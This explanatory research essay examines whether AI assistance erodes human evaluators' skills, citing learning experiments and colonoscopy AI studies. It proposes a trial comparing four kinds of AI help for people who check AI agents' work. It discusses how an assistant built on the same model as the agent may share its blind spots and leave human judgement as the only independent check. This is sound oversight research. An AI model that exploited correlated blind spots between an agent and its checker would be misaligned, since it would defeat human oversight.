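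A second experiment screened 667 people before they had any help, which removed the problem. The gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%, but still significant. Among those with the assistant, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The two groups had similar scores beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, so the way they used it may not have caused the difference.

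*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) tests for the same effect outside experiments, using data from millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform. It links generative AI to less study time and less learning. Because nobody assigned students to use AI, the study provides weaker evidence of causation than the randomized trials, but it covers nearly three years.

AI assistance might hinder learning less for evaluators than it did for these students. Liu's participants saw the correct solution after every wrong answer, so those without AI could learn from their mistakes immediately. Evaluators who find out late whether they were right may learn little from practicing without AI, so they have less learning to lose by using it.

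### Endoscopists with and without AI

Colonoscopy provides evidence about experienced professionals who use AI. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days.

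The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes could have contributed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI in the earlier period. Lost skill could explain this, but so could a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues later described their study as a source of hypotheses, not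 a definitive answer.

A prospective trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
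|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI. Once the analysis allowed for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse afterwards than before. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

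Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in their study had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people have to rely on themselves again. An organisation whose assistant fails for one day could still see that loss, because its evaluators, like the Polish doctors, would be using AI on other days.

There is even less evidence on people who learn the job with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors trained with AI did better independent work, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. A review of randomized trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, identifies unaided performance after such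 training as the priority for future research.

### Whether unaided skill matters

An evaluator who always has the assistant may not need to work without it. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study it discusses, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave detection to AI may use their attention better elsewhere. They compare this to people's use of calculators and autopilots. In their view, the shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it.

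The opposing argument is that an assistant may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. If both come from the same model, both may overlook the same kind of defect, and a person who judges independently is then the only remaining check. Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters:

share of defects found = 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *h*)

Here *a* is the share of defects that the assistant finds, and *h* is the share of the remaining defects that the evaluator finds. Suppose an evaluator who has kept their skill finds half of the defects the assistant misses, while one who has come to rely on the assistant finds a fifth.

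| Assistant finds | Total found, skilled evaluator | Total found, reliant evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 84% |
| 40% | 70% | 52% |
| None | 50% | 20% |

Loss of skill makes people miss 6 more defects in every 100 when they have a good assistant, and 30 more when the assistant shares all of the agent's blind spots. An organisation can easily overlook the larger effect, because tests on familiar defects will show only the increase of 6.

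Evaluators may also contribute less than their overall accuracy suggests. In Xu's experiment, the majority answer of unaided people was right on about half of all questions. But people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, or about 29% of those the model got wrong. The questions the model got wrong were often hard for people too. Stronger models will make fewer mistakes than the small model in that experiment, but people may find the remaining mistakes even harder to catch.

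Evaluators therefore need to preserve their ability to notice when the assistant is wrong, which is a narrower skill than doing the whole job alone. Neither Bastani's exam nor the colonoscopy studies measured this skill. Someone could do poorly without AI and still be good at checking it, or the reverse.

### A trial of the four kinds of help

A trial could compare all four kinds of help on real agent work. Researchers would randomly assign experienced evaluators to criticism, debate, summaries, proposed checks with predicted consequences, or no AI help. The trial would have four rounds:

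1. Everyone judges the same work without help, to measure their starting skill.
2. Each group judges new work for several weeks with its own kind of help, which is switched off on a few random days.
3. Everyone judges the work of a different agent without help.
4. Everyone does another unaided round three months later.

Evaluators would be in the Polish doctors' situation on the days without help in round 2, and in the Norwegian doctors' situation in round 3. If they did badly on the days without help but recovered by round 3, the loss would be temporary.

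Each rating would be a prediction that later events can test, such as the chance that a week's work will need more than two repairs within 12 weeks. The evaluator would submit it immediately and could not change it. Once the outcome was known, the researchers would give the prediction a Brier score, as in the forecasting tournaments. Evaluators would see no outcomes until the last round was over, because otherwise the researchers could not tell how much they had learned from the help and how much from the outcomes.

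All the work, even the lowest rated, would have to go into use or into a realistic test copy, so that rejected work had an outcome too.

The trial should also vary how independent the assistant is of the agent. In each group, half of the evaluators would get an assistant built on the same model as the agent, and half would get one from another developer. Once the outcomes arrived, the researchers could identify the cases the assistant got wrong and compare each group's ratings of those cases with the ratings from people who had no help.

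Such a trial would have to be much larger than the studies of agent records. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 77% to 71%, the gap in Liu's second experiment. The usual formula for comparing two groups gives:

ratings per group = 7.84 × (0.77 × 0.23 + 0.71 × 0.29) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 834

This assumes every rating is independent. Ratings by the same person tend to be similar, so the real number would be higher. Scoring predictions by their probabilities gives more information than marking them right or wrong, which would lower the number somewhat.

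The best choice could differ between organisations. Suppose evaluators gave the most accurate ratings with criticism in round 2, but those who had received it did worse than the no-help group in round 3. A company with a reliable assistant from another developer might still choose criticism and schedule regular practice without it. A company that could only use the agent's own model as its assistant should give more weight to the cases where that assistant was wrong, and choose the help that left evaluators best able to catch its errors.
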